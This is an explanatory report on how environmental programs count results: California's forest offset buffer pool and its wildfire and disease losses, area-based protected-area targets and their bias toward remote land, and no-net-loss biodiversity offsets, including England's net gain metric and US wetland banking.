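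The estimated losses totaled 5.7 to 6.8 million credits, or 95 to 114 percent of the wildfire share. The Board had intended that share to last 100 years, but fire used up nearly all of it in less than ten. The borrowed death rates make two of the estimates less certain, but the audit's total is probably not too high, because the Climate Trust estimated losses of 6.8 million tonnes at three of the projects, where the audit estimated 4.3 to 5.5 million.

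The audit found no sign of a surplus in the other shares that could offset a shortfall for fire. Sudden oak death, a disease spreading through coastal California and Oregon, is especially deadly to tanoak, and 20 projects held 14.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in living tanoak. In three speculative scenarios, the disease destroyed between 4.7 and 9.1 million credits, or 82 to 159 percent of the share for all diseases and insects. The regional-average baseline also tends to over-credit some forests, including tanoak stands, so it has drawn many trees that are unusually likely to die into the program.

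The pool is also weaker than its contribution rates suggest, because projects contribute a share of their credited carbon while the pool covers losses from all their standing trees. Suppose a forest holds 400 tonnes of carbon per acre against a baseline of 300, and so earns 100 credits per acre. A fire that releases a quarter of the carbon brings the forest down to its baseline, and the Board has to cancel all 100 credits. Across 74 projects, contributions came to 16.8 percent of the credits but only 4.5 percent of the carbon in the trees.

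### How large the pool would have to be

The audit covered past fires and one disease. Wu, Badgley and colleagues (2026), in *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks*, estimated the risk from fire, drought and insects across the contiguous United States. They combined forest surveys, satellite data and models of disturbance, and used machine learning to map each area's chance of at least one reversal in 100 years. They defined a reversal as a loss of 10 percent or more of a forest's carbon.

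UC Santa Barbara's *Carbon markets underestimate the risks U.S. forests face from climate change* reports that the area likely to have a reversal from wildfire grew from 10 to 33 percent when the team included climate change. The increases for drought (19 to 21 percent) and insects (23 to 25 percent) were much smaller. Large parts of Idaho, Southern California, Arizona and New Mexico had at least an 80 percent chance of losing carbon to fire.

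The team then calculated that 116 existing California projects would need a buffer of 82.4 million tonnes, about 6.2 times their current one, according to Tsinghua University, where the lead author works. When the team varied the future climate, the severity of disturbances, the amount of salvage logging and the treatment of regrowth, dead trees and wood products, the required buffer ranged from 2.2 to 8.0 times the current one, with an average of 6.3.

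Dividing 82.4 million by 6.2 gives a current buffer of about 13 million credits, less than half the 28.3 million that the Board reported for the whole pool in 2025. The figure is probably lower because the comparison covers only natural risks, which is how Danny Cullenward, a co-author, describes it in the Kleinman Center's *An Empirical Approach to Quantifying Forest Carbon Risks*. About 44 percent of contributions were for financial and management risks. Even if the Board could spend the entire pool on natural losses at these 116 projects, it would need a pool nearly three times as large.

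The Nature Conservancy, which had a scientist on the team, gives a milder summary of the study. It notes that many forests keep much of their carbon after a disturbance and recover, and it considers the Board "on the right track". Recovery is one reason for the low end of the range, but even then the pool is less than half the necessary size. Badgley and Cullenward worked on both the audit and the newer study, so the two are not fully independent, although they use different methods.

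### Fires since the audit

In *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem*, written for CarbonPlan, Badgley (2025) estimated that fire had consumed almost 40 percent of the pool by September 2025. That was twice the share set aside for fire and about twice what the audit had found less than four years earlier.

The official balance was higher because it left out a 2020 fire. The Lionshead Fire burned the Warm Springs project in Oregon, and the rules gave the owner 23 months to submit a verified estimate of the remaining carbon. Five years later, the public still had no figure. The Board and the project's registry had told CarbonPlan that the owner had reported properly and that the information was not public for technical reasons. Including the fire would have reduced the 28.3 million credits by roughly 10 percent, to about 25.5 million. Delays like this always inflate the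 pool's balance, because the pool receives contributions when the Board issues credits, but cancellations can come years after a fire.

The tribe that owned the project has formally ended it, according to Carbon Pulse's *Tribe formally pulls California-registered forest carbon offset project destroyed by wildfire* (March 2026). City Journal's *Wildfires Are Burning California's Climate Offsets*, a highly critical article in an opinion magazine, puts the tribe's earnings from the project at about $25 million.

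More projects burned that summer. In July, Badgley (2026), in *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*, expected the pool to lose over 500,000 credits, about 2 percent of what remained, because of a fire at Opal Mountain in central Oregon. The fire had covered just over half the project when he made that estimate, and it eventually burned more than 85 percent. He expected losses at least as large at Colville in eastern Washington, which had already burned in 2021. City Journal, citing CarbonPlan's data, reports that nearly 80,000 acres of enrolled land burned in 2026. Acreage doesn't measure how much carbon was lost, so the pool's losses will remain uncertain until surveyors have measured the surviving trees.

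### A small reserve and a pull toward risky land

In UPR's *Forest carbon credits may be underestimating climate risks, study finds* (2026), William Anderegg, the Nature study's senior author, says there is a shortfall because contribution rates are too low and many projects are in very high-risk areas.

Raising everyone's contribution would fix only the first problem and might make the second one worse. Projects now contribute 8 to 10 percent of their credits to cover natural risks. If that rate were multiplied by 6.3, every project would contribute 50 to 63 percent, including those in Ohio and New York, where a reversal is unlikely. Owners there would have little reason to join, and the pool would have to rely more on owners in fire-prone places.

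The current rates already favour risky land, because forest owners in upstate New York and dry eastern Oregon contribute credits on the same scale. An owner in Oregon receives most of the credits at the start, contributes nothing extra for the fire risk, and keeps the money if the trees burn. Just over a month after the Board approved Klamath East's termination, the project's owner listed 87 percent of its land as four new projects, which the rules allow after an unintentional reversal. No tree would back two sets of credits at once, but the owner could receive a second large payment for land that had already used up 0.93 million of the pool's credits.

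Another rule may attract projects to the fire-prone West. At least half the offsets a company uses must come from projects with direct environmental benefits in California. Opal Mountain qualified in 2024 because its owners said their fire management would reduce the smoke drifting into the state, a claim that would be hard for an owner in Ohio to make. However, City Journal reports that many of the measures were still at the planning stage.

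The program is known to have many projects on risky land, but it is less certain that its rules drew them there. Owners of western forests might have enrolled anyway because their land holds a lot of carbon. Investors are still choosing the region. *Investor Buys 9,300 Acres of Southern Oregon Forest to Sell Carbon Credits* (Megaw, 2026) reported one such purchase in November.

Contributions that varied with local risk would address both problems. A draft tool for the Paris Agreement's carbon crediting mechanism does this, using a worldwide extension of the Nature study. Cullenward, who sits on the panel that released the draft, says few other programs have been willing to base their risk figures on published data.

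### When thinning counts as a loss

Removing small trees and brush, or burning them under controlled conditions, can make a severe wildfire less likely. Either method also reduces the forest's carbon, at least for a while, which can put an owner who thins at a disadvantage.

Suppose a project has received one million credits and its trees hold 3.7 million tonnes, the average ratio in the audit. Thinning 5 percent of that carbon in one year removes 185,000 tonnes. Growth elsewhere in the forest and long-lived wood products would offset part of this, but the rest can count as an intentional reversal, which the owner has to compensate for. Active fire management is rewarded with a smaller contribution to the pool, a reduction of at most 20,000 credits in this example.

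CARB treats prescribed fire more leniently. In *Appendix 5*, its replies to comments on the 2026 rule changes, it says a burn can count as unintentional if the responsible fire authority approved it and nobody was negligent, in which case the pool can cover the loss. CFCC, one of the commenters, wanted similar relief for fuel breaks and occasional harvests, with ten years for the carbon to grow back. CARB said this was outside the scope of the changes but might fit a later update of the protocol.

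The evidence that this conflict has made forests more flammable is weak. Pacific Forest Trust's *Improving CARB Offset Protocols* (2026) warns that managing land only for carbon sacrifices fire resilience, but it offers no study and promotes a different kind of credit. CFCC cites research in which prescribed burns reduced wildfire severity in the western United States by an average of 16 percent. This research supports burning, but doesn't show that enrolled owners burn or thin less than their neighbours. The studies in the previous section found that owners barely changed how they managed enrolled forests, which suggests that the credits haven't yet discouraged much thinning.

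### The 2026 rules and the protocol review

In late May 2026 California adopted a new version of its carbon market, which will probably cut wildfire prevention funding by $200 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fire-prone California could lose hundreds of millions of dollars for wildfire prevention* (2026). Under the accompanying rules on reversals, deadlines run from the day firefighters contain a wildfire. Owners have two months to notify the Board, 24 months to report the loss and 30 months to have it verified. A fixed starting date should make late reports easier to spot, though the final deadline is seven months later than before.

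The Board also changed what "conservative" means for estimates of a reversal. When the Board issues credits, a conservative estimate is more likely to give the owner too few than too many. After a fire, a conservative estimate must now lean toward overstating the carbon that remains. Suppose a forest held one million tonnes before a fire and surveyors think it now holds between 500,000 and 600,000. The middle of that range implies a loss of 450,000 tonnes, but with an estimate at the top, only 400,000 credits would be cancelled. If the middle is right, the pool keeps 50,000 credits that should have been cancelled.

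The Board says it wants cancellations to reflect real losses rather than statistical artefacts. CFCC replied that where the loss is real, the gap is "unrecognized atmospheric harm". Developers benefit when the pool covers more of their losses, but they seem to be right here. The change protects the pool's balance, which is only a proxy for whether the carbon is still in the trees.

Slow diseases raise a similar difficulty because owners must show that a loss happened in a particular reporting period before the pool will cover it. Anew Climate, a developer, says this is practically impossible for pests that kill trees over many years. The Board answers that its protocol already requires annual accounting and that verifiers can't reliably identify the cause of old deaths. Both may be right, in which case some of the tanoak losses would never appear as withdrawals from the pool.

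None of these changes alters the contribution rates, which are part of the forest protocol. SB 840, a state law passed in 2025, requires the Board to report to the legislature on offsets by the end of 2026 and to update all its offset protocols by 1 January 2029 and every five years after that. Under the new deadlines, owners whose forests burned in the summer of 2026 have until about early 2029 to verify their losses. The Board may therefore have to decide on new contribution rates before it has official figures for those fires.

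## Counting protected hectares

A carbon program has to estimate, however badly, what would have happened to a forest without it. Governments usually report new parks and reserves in hectares, a count that requires no such estimate. A hectare of glacier adds as much to the total as a hectare of lowland forest that a rancher was about to clear.

### Two targets and their conditions

In 2010, members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Aichi targets for 2020. Target 11 called for conserving at least 17 percent of land and inland waters and 10 percent of coasts and seas. Its successor, Target 3 of the Kunming-Montreal framework, commonly called "30 by 30", raises both figures to 30 percent by 2030.

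Target 11 required governments to manage protected areas effectively and equitably, connect them well and spread them across the different kinds of ecosystem. Target 3 adds that the areas must be effectively conserved as well as managed, which shifts the emphasis toward measurable results for wildlife. It also requires governments to respect the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities.

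The coverage figures below come from Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*, the front page of the official database. The last row is an estimate the UN Secretary-General gave shortly before the October 2026 biodiversity summit in Armenia, according to Common Dreams' *As Biodiversity Summit Begins*.

| | Land and inland waters | Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Aichi Target 11, for 2020 | 17% | 10% |
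| Kunming-Montreal Target 3, for 2030 | 30% | 30% |
| Official coverage, August 2026 | 18.45% | 10.03% |
| Protected areas alone, August 2026 | 17.36% | 9.81% |
| Coverage in 2030 if countries keep their current commitments | 26% | 12% |

The difference between the third and fourth rows is land and sea under "other effective area-based conservation measures" (OECMs), a newer category for places that conserve wildlife but aren't protected areas. OECMs helped bring marine coverage above the Aichi level in April 2026, more than five years after the deadline, according to IUCN.

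Countries report far less about the conditions. The next table draws on Protected Planet (2024), the first official review of Target 3. Key Biodiversity Areas are sites scientists have identified as critical for the survival of species or ecosystems.

| Condition in Target 3 | What the 2024 review could report |
|---|---|
| Important places | 32% of Key Biodiversity Areas had no protection at all |
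| Representative | A quarter of ecoregions had more than 30% coverage |
| Well connected | 8.52% of land was both protected and connected |
| Effective | 177 countries and territories had assessed the management of at least one protected area |
| Equitably governed | Governance assessments existed for 0.22% of the area covered on land |

The reporting rules make this imbalance likely to continue. *Assessing coverage of the monitoring framework of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (Affinito, Butchart and colleagues, 2025) checked which parts of each target the agreed indicators would track. For Target 3, tracking them all depends on breakdowns of the coverage figure, such as coverage of important sites, which countries may leave out. National plans have a similar gap. A July 2026 draft of the official global review found that countries' own targets match the qualitative parts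 of Target 3 less well (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress*, 2026).

### Ten times the area, a third of the benefit

Suppose a government has enough money for one of two purchases. It can protect 1,000 remote hectares, each with a 2 percent chance of being cleared by 2050, or 100 hectares beside a new road, each with a 60 percent chance. If protection works perfectly, the expected loss that each purchase avoids is

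remote land: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 hectares

roadside land: 100 × 0.60 = 60 hectares

The remote block adds ten times as much protected area as the roadside block but avoids only a third as much loss. A ministry that has to report coverage will choose the remote block and report accurate figures.

Farmers and loggers bid up the price of land they want, so the cheapest land to protect tends to be remote land that nobody was going to clear. A government that wants to protect as many hectares as possible for its money is therefore likely to choose land under little threat without intending to.

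The result depends on the assumptions. The remote block would be the better purchase if rangers stopped less than a third of the clearing beside the road, if more than two thirds of it moved to the next valley, or if the remote block's own chance of clearance were above 6 percent.

### Where the parks are

In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) compared protected land in 147 countries with each country's land as a whole. In most of them, protected land was higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities. The bias was stronger for areas with stricter protection. They concluded that protected areas are mostly in places where they can prevent the least clearing, even if protection is perfect.

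High, steep land can still have rare species on it, so remoteness alone doesn't prove that a park is in the wrong place. Venter and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity* by comparing a map of protected areas with the ranges of 4,118 threatened mammals, birds and amphibians. They found that 17 percent of the species were in no protected area, and 85 percent had too little protected range to make their survival likely. Expanding coverage to 17 percent of land in the cheapest way would have covered only 6 percent more species. For one and a half times the cost, planners who also considered where the species lived could have adequately covered five times as many.

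In *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations of biodiversity conventions* (2018), Venter and colleagues found that new protected areas, like old ones, tended to avoid good farmland, and their locations did not match concentrations of threatened species. Between 2004 and 2014, expansion brought 85 threatened vertebrate species into the network for the first time. If governments had chosen sites to cover more of these species, they could have added 3,086 by protecting the same area of land, or 2,553 by spending the same amount of money.

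The problem seems to be continuing. The UN Statistics Division's *Life on land* reports that the average protected share of a Key Biodiversity Area rose from 25 percent in 2000 to 45 percent in 2025, but most of the progress came before 2015. UA.News' *COP17 in Yerevan*, a summary of a Mongabay report, says only 14 percent of threatened species have adequate habitat protection. That is close to the 15 percent implied by the 2014 study, although the two figures may not cover the same species or use the same test.

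### Estimating what a park prevents

Comparing a park with all unprotected land is a poor way to estimate the park's impact, because much of that land is flat and close to roads, which makes it easier to clear. If a country loses 2 percent of its protected forest and 12 percent of its other forest over ten years, protection would seem, by this comparison, to have saved 10 percent of the forest inside the parks.

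Matching corrects for part of the difference. Researchers pair each protected plot with an unprotected one of similar slope, elevation, soil and distance from roads and towns. If the matched plots lost 5 percent of their forest and the protected plots lost 2 percent, the estimated impact is 3 percent of the protected forest. The simple comparison overstated this impact by a factor of more than three.

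In *Global protected area impacts* (2011), Joppa and Pfaff applied this method to the same number of countries. Protection reduced the conversion of natural land in 75 percent of them, but in about 80 percent of countries, controlling for the land's characteristics cut the estimated effect by half or more.

Later studies have used larger samples and other outcomes. *A forest loss report card for the world's protected areas* (Wolf et al., 2021) examined more than 18,000 protected areas and estimated that they reduced deforestation rates by 41 percent. Protected areas covered 15.7 percent of the world's forest, but adjusting for their effectiveness lowered the protected share to 6.5 percent. *A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas at resisting anthropogenic pressures* (Geldmann et al., 2019) found that a combined index of human pressure had changed no more favourably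 over 15 years across 12,315 protected areas than on matched land outside them.

For animals, the average result is better. *Protected areas slow declines unevenly across the tetrapod tree of life* (Nowakowski et al., 2023) compared trends in 2,239 populations of land vertebrates. Those in protected areas declined by 0.4 percent a year, against 1.8 percent at similar unprotected sites. But *Protected areas have a mixed impact on waterbirds, but management helps* (Wauchope et al., 2022) compared numbers before and after protection, as well as between protected and unprotected sites, and found mixed effects. Waterbirds were more likely to benefit at sites managed for them or their habitat.

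Matching can only account for measured differences. If a plot was left unprotected because a company already planned to mine it, and the data don't show the plan, the comparison will overstate the park's effect. The same will happen if the park pushes loggers onto the matched plots. A forest map also would not show that hunters had emptied a park of animals while its trees remained.

### The case against area targets

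In 2018 Barnes, Glew and colleagues argued in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy* that governments should abandon area targets. They assume that global targets change what governments do. Only the percentages in Target 11 were numeric, simple and cheap to measure, so governments focused on them and gave the target's other conditions less attention. Since protection costs more where people want to use the land, a government pursuing coverage will look for large areas that few people want. Those are seldom the places where protection does most for biodiversity, and a poor choice is hard to reverse because protected areas are nearly permanent.

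They name Goodhart's law as the explanation. They also point out that nobody would judge a health service by its number of beds without asking whether it had trained staff or whether its patients survived.

The studies of location support the premise about cost, and the other premises are plausible. However, Barnes and colleagues get one supporting figure wrong. They cite the 2014 study by Venter's team as showing that protected areas leave out over 85 percent of threatened vertebrates, but the study found that over 85 percent had inadequate coverage and 17 percent had none.

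Their conclusion also goes further than the argument requires. If the problem is that only one part of the target has a number, governments could put numbers on the other parts. Barnes and colleagues suggest this themselves as a temporary measure, for example by requiring at least half of the network to exceed a minimum management standard. They also want countries to commit to a rate of progress, because a threshold puts no further pressure on a country that has passed it. More than 50 countries and territories already report at least 30 percent coverage on land, according to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026).

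In *The mismeasure of conservation*, Pressey, Visconti and colleagues (2021) treat impact, which includes recovery as well as avoided loss, as one of the basic purposes of protection. They found that the targets then under negotiation for the new framework relied overwhelmingly on measures that did not inform decision-makers about impact. Money allocated using such measures may go to places where it achieves little. Another of their premises is that planners can predict impact well enough to set targets for it.

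The last premise is the most doubtful, because a target for avoided loss needs a baseline, and a government would benefit from a pessimistic one, much as California's forest owners do. Credits for averted loss, covered in the next section, have the same weakness. Matching protected land with similar unprotected land afterwards is safer than forecasting, because the comparison land exists and outsiders can check it. A government could still improve its score by building roads through the unprotected land. Predicted impact seems more useful for deciding where to put the next park than for judging whether a country has succeeded.

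### Parks on paper and places with another purpose

Conservationists use the term "paper park" for a protected area that exists in law but has too little money, staff or regulation to change what happens there. In 2024, official protection covered 8.4 percent of the ocean, but according to Protected Planet only 5.7 percent was in protected areas that had at least begun operating with a management plan. Only 2.8 percent was in areas that ban extraction or allow only light extraction, such as low-impact fishing.

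Staffing seems to matter a great deal. *Capacity shortfalls hinder the performance of marine protected areas globally* (Gill et al., 2017) compared management records with fish surveys and found that ecological effects were 2.9 times as large in areas with enough staff as in those without. If a park service doubles its area on the same budget, each ranger has twice as much ground to cover, so expansion can weaken the parks that already worked. UA.News reports that current spending on protected and conserved areas is about $24 billion a year, while the need is $100 billion to $180 billion.

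Counts based on condition can be far lower than official coverage. Wildlife Trusts Wales estimates that only 2.1 percent of Welsh land and 1.2 percent of Welsh seas meet the criteria for effective conservation, according to The National Wales' *Wales off track on 2030 nature goals, report warns* (2026). The charity is campaigning for more funding, so its estimate isn't neutral, but few governments publish anything comparable. The official database of protected areas gained about 10,000 areas between its November 2025 and May 2026 releases. Protected Planet (2025) and Protected Planet's *May 2026 update of the WDPCA and GD-PAME* (2026) show that neither release added any records to the companion database on how well protected areas are managed.

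A protected area must have conservation as its main objective. An OECM can exist for another reason, such as supplying water, but it must achieve lasting benefits for biodiversity, which is, on paper, a stricter standard for results than protected areas have to meet. By August 2026, OECMs covered 1.09 percent of the world's land and inland waters, or roughly 1.5 million square kilometres.

Counting these places makes sense if the aim is to know how much land is well managed. But if a water company has kept people out of its catchment for 80 years, registering the catchment as an OECM adds to national coverage without changing anything there. The registration may have some impact later if it makes the land harder to sell for housing.

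Indigenous and traditional territories outside the official network cover at least 13.6 percent of the world's land, according to Protected Planet. Adding all of them to the 18.45 percent already counted would take coverage past 30 percent as soon as it was announced. Recognition could still strengthen communities' rights, which the target's wording requires. But the pursuit of hectares can also work against those rights. In Liberia, UA.News reports, campaigners have asked the government and its partners to postpone the proposed 172,000-hectare Kwa National Park until surrounding communities can formalise their claims to land.

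### What area targets do well

Area is much easier to verify than impact. An outsider can check a boundary against a map and a law, and every country can use the same unit. Our World in Data (2026) warns that some countries seldom update their records and that many underreport, but these errors are fairly easy to correct.

Barnes and colleagues concede that a simple percentage is a powerful motivator. Coverage has grown by about 1.1 percentage points on land and 1.7 at sea since 2022, according to Down To Earth's *30x30 target’s race to protect nature slowed by extractive industry*, though nobody knows how much of that would have happened without the target. Reaching 30 percent on land by 2030 would take another 11.5 points, about ten times the recent gain. The short deadline will make large uncontested areas even more attractive to governments.

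The remote land may also come under threat later. If a new road raised the risk in the example from 2 to 20 percent, the expected loss on the 1,000 hectares would be 200 hectares. Protecting them early would have been cheap, and easier politically than buying out a mining company. But early protection only helps if the boundary holds when the company arrives. The same Down To Earth article describes an analysis by Earth Insight and other groups, which found oil and gas blocks overlapping nearly 62 million hectares of protected and conserved areas in the tropics, and mining concessions overlapping another 43 million. The roadside forest will also probably be gone by the time the remote block needs defending.

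Defenders of wilderness would argue that intact land has value of its own. Large predators need a lot of space, and an undisturbed river basin can't be assembled from fragments. If each remote hectare were worth more than three times as much as a roadside one, the remote block would be the better purchase even with a 2 percent risk. But a park makes no difference on land that nobody would disturb, however valuable that land is. Barnes and colleagues propose a separate target for wilderness, so that governments could get credit for protecting remote land without presenting it as progress against extinction.

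## No net loss accounting for habitats and wetlands

A biodiversity offset can cause clearing, whereas a park on land that nobody would have cleared only wastes money. An offset is a habitat gain in one place meant to compensate for damage in another, and regulators accept it as a reason to allow the damage. If they overestimate the gain, the damage still happens, with less compensation than they counted on.

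The usual rule is no net loss, under which counted gains must at least equal counted losses. Developers should first avoid and reduce damage, then repair what they can on site, and offset only the rest. *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future* counts at least 37 countries whose laws require or enable offsets for some kinds of damage. *The global extent of biodiversity offset implementation under no net loss policies* maps 12,983 offset projects covering roughly 154,000 square kilometres, an area larger than England.

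### The parts of a habitat trade

Suppose a company wants to build a port on 10 hectares of marsh and offers to turn drained farmland back into marsh further along the coast. The regulator needs a unit for comparing the two sites. Hectares measure area but not habitat quality. A score that combines area and condition includes both, but it also means that a smaller site in good condition can count as much as a larger one in poor condition.

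The exchange ratio sets how much the company must gain for each unit it destroys. At two to one, it has to restore 20 hectares for the 10 it destroys, which still leaves 10 if half the work fails. The gain also depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the restoration. If the sea wall was about to give way and flood the fields anyway, the restoration adds little. Bulldozers can remove the marsh in a week, but its replacement may need 20 years, and the birds need somewhere else to breed in the meantime. Finally, somebody has to enforce the promise by inspecting the site in year 15 and making the company fix whatever has failed.

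Few people have checked how such trades turn out. *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* (zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues, 2019), a global review, searched 15,715 articles and found 32 that reported observed results. Those studies cover about 2 percent of the known offset area. Among projects that created or restored habitat, 7 of the 11 with a ratio above one achieved no net loss on everything the researchers measured, compared with 2 of the 12 with lower ratios. Higher ratios probably help, but the review often had to multiply animal density by site area, so larger sites scored better almost automatically. Compliance with the rules ranged from 4 to 75 percent, although each study defined it differently.

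### Protecting habitat that was already safe

The port company would add habitat, but many developers instead pay to protect existing habitat that is supposedly at risk, and count the loss they prevent as a gain. The value of this kind of offset, called an averted-loss offset, depends entirely on the baseline, which is the loss assumed to happen without protection.

Suppose a developer clears 10 hectares of woodland that would otherwise have survived, and protects 100 hectares elsewhere. The regulator assumes that 10 percent of the protected area would have been lost without protection, so it counts 10 hectares as saved and records no net loss. If only 1 percent would have been lost, protection saves one hectare.

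| Hectares of woodland | True risk 10% | True risk 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 110 | 110 |
| After the trade | 100 | 100 |
| Without the trade | 100 | 109 |
| Effect of the trade | 0 | −9 |

At a risk of 1 percent, the developer would have to protect 1,000 hectares to make up for the 10. Overstating the risk therefore saves the developer the price of 900 hectares. Maron and colleagues point out this incentive. They also point out that if the law would have required anyone who cleared the protected woodland to offset the clearing, protecting it has no net benefit, even if the clearing was certain to happen.

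Australian governments have relied heavily on averted-loss offsets. One program in New South Wales allowed the clearing of 21,928 hectares of native vegetation against 83,459 hectares of offsets, mostly protection of existing vegetation, according to a review by zu Ermgassen and colleagues. With protection as the only gain, the program would break even only if about 26 percent of the protected vegetation would otherwise have disappeared. The review found that assumed rates of decline were commonly higher than the real ones, so any gains would arrive many decades later. None of the six studies of averted-loss offsets in the review showed that the offsets had achieved no net loss.

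Under a separate scheme in the west of the state, landholders cleared more than 40,000 hectares of vegetated grazing land. The researchers who evaluated the scheme used a model to conclude that it had broadly maintained or improved native vegetation, because better management of the protected land would make up for the lost area. Zu Ermgassen and his co-authors doubt this because conservation work at other offset sites had often failed.

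Offsets based on averted loss can work where the threat to habitat is real. Bull (2026), in *Nature finance*, cites a 2022 study that found Madagascar's biggest mine on track to achieve no net loss of forest. The mine's offsets slowed clearing in forests that farmers were cutting down. The researchers estimated this effect afterwards by comparing those forests with similar ones elsewhere, so a regulator approving a project in advance doesn't have that evidence.

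### Compared with what?

Even with the correct baseline, the woodland in the example shrinks from 110 hectares to 100. The trade causes no net loss only because the region would have lost 10 hectares anyway. Maron (2018) found that no-net-loss policies often did not specify their baseline.

A region with 1,000 hectares of habitat that loses 1 percent a year to causes outside the offset rules will have about 818 hectares after 20 years. Every project in the region could meet a no-net-loss standard against that declining baseline while nearly a fifth of the habitat disappeared. The University of Queensland's *Lost in translation* (2018) quotes Maron as saying that this kind of policy can be a disaster for a threatened species heading for extinction.

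The alternative is a fixed reference, such as the amount of habitat on both sites before the project. Under that rule, protecting the 100 hectares does not count as a gain, and the developer has to create or improve enough habitat to replace the 10. South Africa, England and Australia's Northern Territory require outcomes of this kind, according to Maron and her colleagues' review of offsets.

The same problem affects national and global goals. In *Setting robust biodiversity goals*, Maron, Juffe-Bignoli and colleagues (2021) argued that the draft Kunming-Montreal framework didn't state clear outcomes. Their proposed wording, set out in The Nature Conservancy's *Biodiversity Conservation*, called for no net loss of ecosystem area, integrity, function and connectivity by 2030, relative to 2020 levels, followed by a net recovery of at least 10 percent by 2050. It also ruled out any loss of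 irreplaceable ecosystems, because a fixed total would still let a country replace an ancient bog with a larger new pond.

A declining baseline can be reasonable because it counts only the damage the developer caused, and it would be odd to make a road builder compensate for losses caused by farming. But a regulator who asks each developer to cancel only their own damage needs another policy to stop the rest of the decline. The same is true with a fixed reference for each project. Even if the port company replaces its 10 hectares of marsh in full, farmers can still drain the marsh next door.

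### England's net gain metric

In England, biodiversity net gain has applied to major developments since 12 February 2024 and to small ones since 2 April 2024. Mondaq's *New and amended BNG exemptions incoming* gives the objective as an increase of at least 10 percent over the value of the site's habitat before development. The government's metric calculates that value in biodiversity units:

units = hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

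Distinctiveness runs from 0 for tarmac to 8 for the rarest habitats, and condition from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Strategic significance adds up to 15 percent where a local plan has marked the site for nature. For new habitat, the developer multiplies the result by factors that allow for the difficulty of creating it, the years it will take to mature and, if it is off site, its distance from the development.

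Suppose a builder buys 4 hectares of ordinary grass, with a distinctiveness of 2, in moderate condition and with no strategic significance. The builder puts houses and roads on 1.8 hectares and promises to turn the other 2.2 into flower-rich meadow, with a distinctiveness of 4, in good condition. The meadow is easy to create but takes ten years, for which the metric applies a factor of about 0.70. Leaving out the few units that gardens would earn, the calculation is

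before: 4 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 16 units

after: 2.2 × 4 × 3 × 1 × 0.70 ≈ 18.5 units

The site needed 17.6 units, so it passes, gaining nearly 16 percent in units despite having 45 percent less open land. This may be a good exchange, since a real meadow supports far more insects and flowers than a grazed field. But if the estate's management company mows the meadow like a lawn, it will remain ordinary grass in moderate condition, worth 2.2 × 2 × 2, or 8.8 units, which is 45 percent less than the original field.

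In *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain* (2021), zu Ermgassen and other researchers studied six English councils that adopted the policy early. They found that the approved plans would reduce the area of non-urban habitat by 34 percent, in return for smaller areas of better habitat later. About 95 percent of the promised biodiversity units were on the development sites, where the researchers thought councils might be unable to enforce them. Bull cites a later study that puts the off-site share at about 7 percent, so most units were still promised on-site.

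*Lost Nature* (2024), a University of Sheffield survey of 42 housing developments for the campaign group Wild Justice, found that about half of the ecological features required by planning conditions were present. Councils had approved those developments before net gain became compulsory, so the survey doesn't test the metric. But it suggests that councils often fail to check what developers have built, and using the metric doesn't provide extra staff for these checks.

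England requires developers to maintain biodiversity gains for at least 30 years, but the houses they build will probably stand for much longer. Dhond, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2026) note in *Permanence Risks to Biodiversity and Nature-Based Carbon Offsets* that the English rules require a legal agreement and a management plan but only encourage developers to set money aside for the work. In the 137 studies of biodiversity and carbon offsets they reviewed, the most common risks were limited data, non-compliance, and poor management and monitoring.

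### England's rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Between May and July 2025 the government consulted on relaxing the rules for smaller sites. Bull says the original proposals would have raised the size threshold considerably and eliminated demand for off-site offsets. The government chose a narrower exemption. Since 6 August 2026, sites of up to 0.2 hectares have been exempt unless the development harms priority habitat on the site, according to Defra's *Biodiversity net gain amendments and transitional arrangements published* (2026).

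According to Irwin Mitchell's *What’s ahead for BNG*, the government accepts that this will produce fewer biodiversity units in the short term, but defends it because paperwork costs are proportionately highest for the smallest projects. That is a fair point, since managing a strip of grass behind two houses for 30 years may cost more than its value to wildlife justifies. But the metric will no longer record losses on those sites, and anyone with a site slightly above 0.2 hectares has a reason to redraw its boundary. *New BNG exemptions come into force amid mounting criticism of evidence base* (2026), published by CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, reports that the government's own independent advisers called the evidence behind the changes "not fit for purpose".

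The government also removed a separate exemption for small self-build housing. Developers of small sites previously had to prefer on-site gains but may now treat registered off-site gains as equal, as Birketts' *New BNG Exemptions to apply from 6 August 2026* (2026) explains. This may help wildlife if it replaces scattered patches of neglected grass with a larger reserve that somebody is paid to manage. Major infrastructure projects come under the rules in November 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Defra revises England's biodiversity net gain regime following twin consultations* (2026).

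The government also plans to change the distance factor. Developers currently lose units if they buy habitat outside the planning authority or natural region where they build. Gowling WLG's *Biodiversity net gain* describes the new boundaries, which will be those of the 48 areas with nature recovery strategies. These areas are larger than the planning authorities, of which there are 337. Developers will have more sites to choose from without a penalty, and some of the new habitat will be further from the people who lost the old habitat. The United States has decades of experience with this kind of market.

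### Wetland banking in the United States

In 1989 President George H. W. Bush adopted no net loss of wetlands as a national goal. The Clean Water Act already required a permit to fill many wetlands, and regulators now expected developers to compensate for the wetlands they filled, usually by building a replacement on the same property. Landowners found this burdensome, and environmental groups argued that the new wetlands didn't make up for the losses.

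*Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (National Research Council, 2001) supported the environmental groups. Permits in the 1990s required nearly two acres of compensation for each acre filled, which would have been a net gain if developers had delivered it and the wetlands had functioned. The committee found too few records to tell how much of the required compensation existed, and concluded that the program wasn't achieving no net loss of wetland functions, such as storing floodwater, filtering pollution and supporting wildlife.

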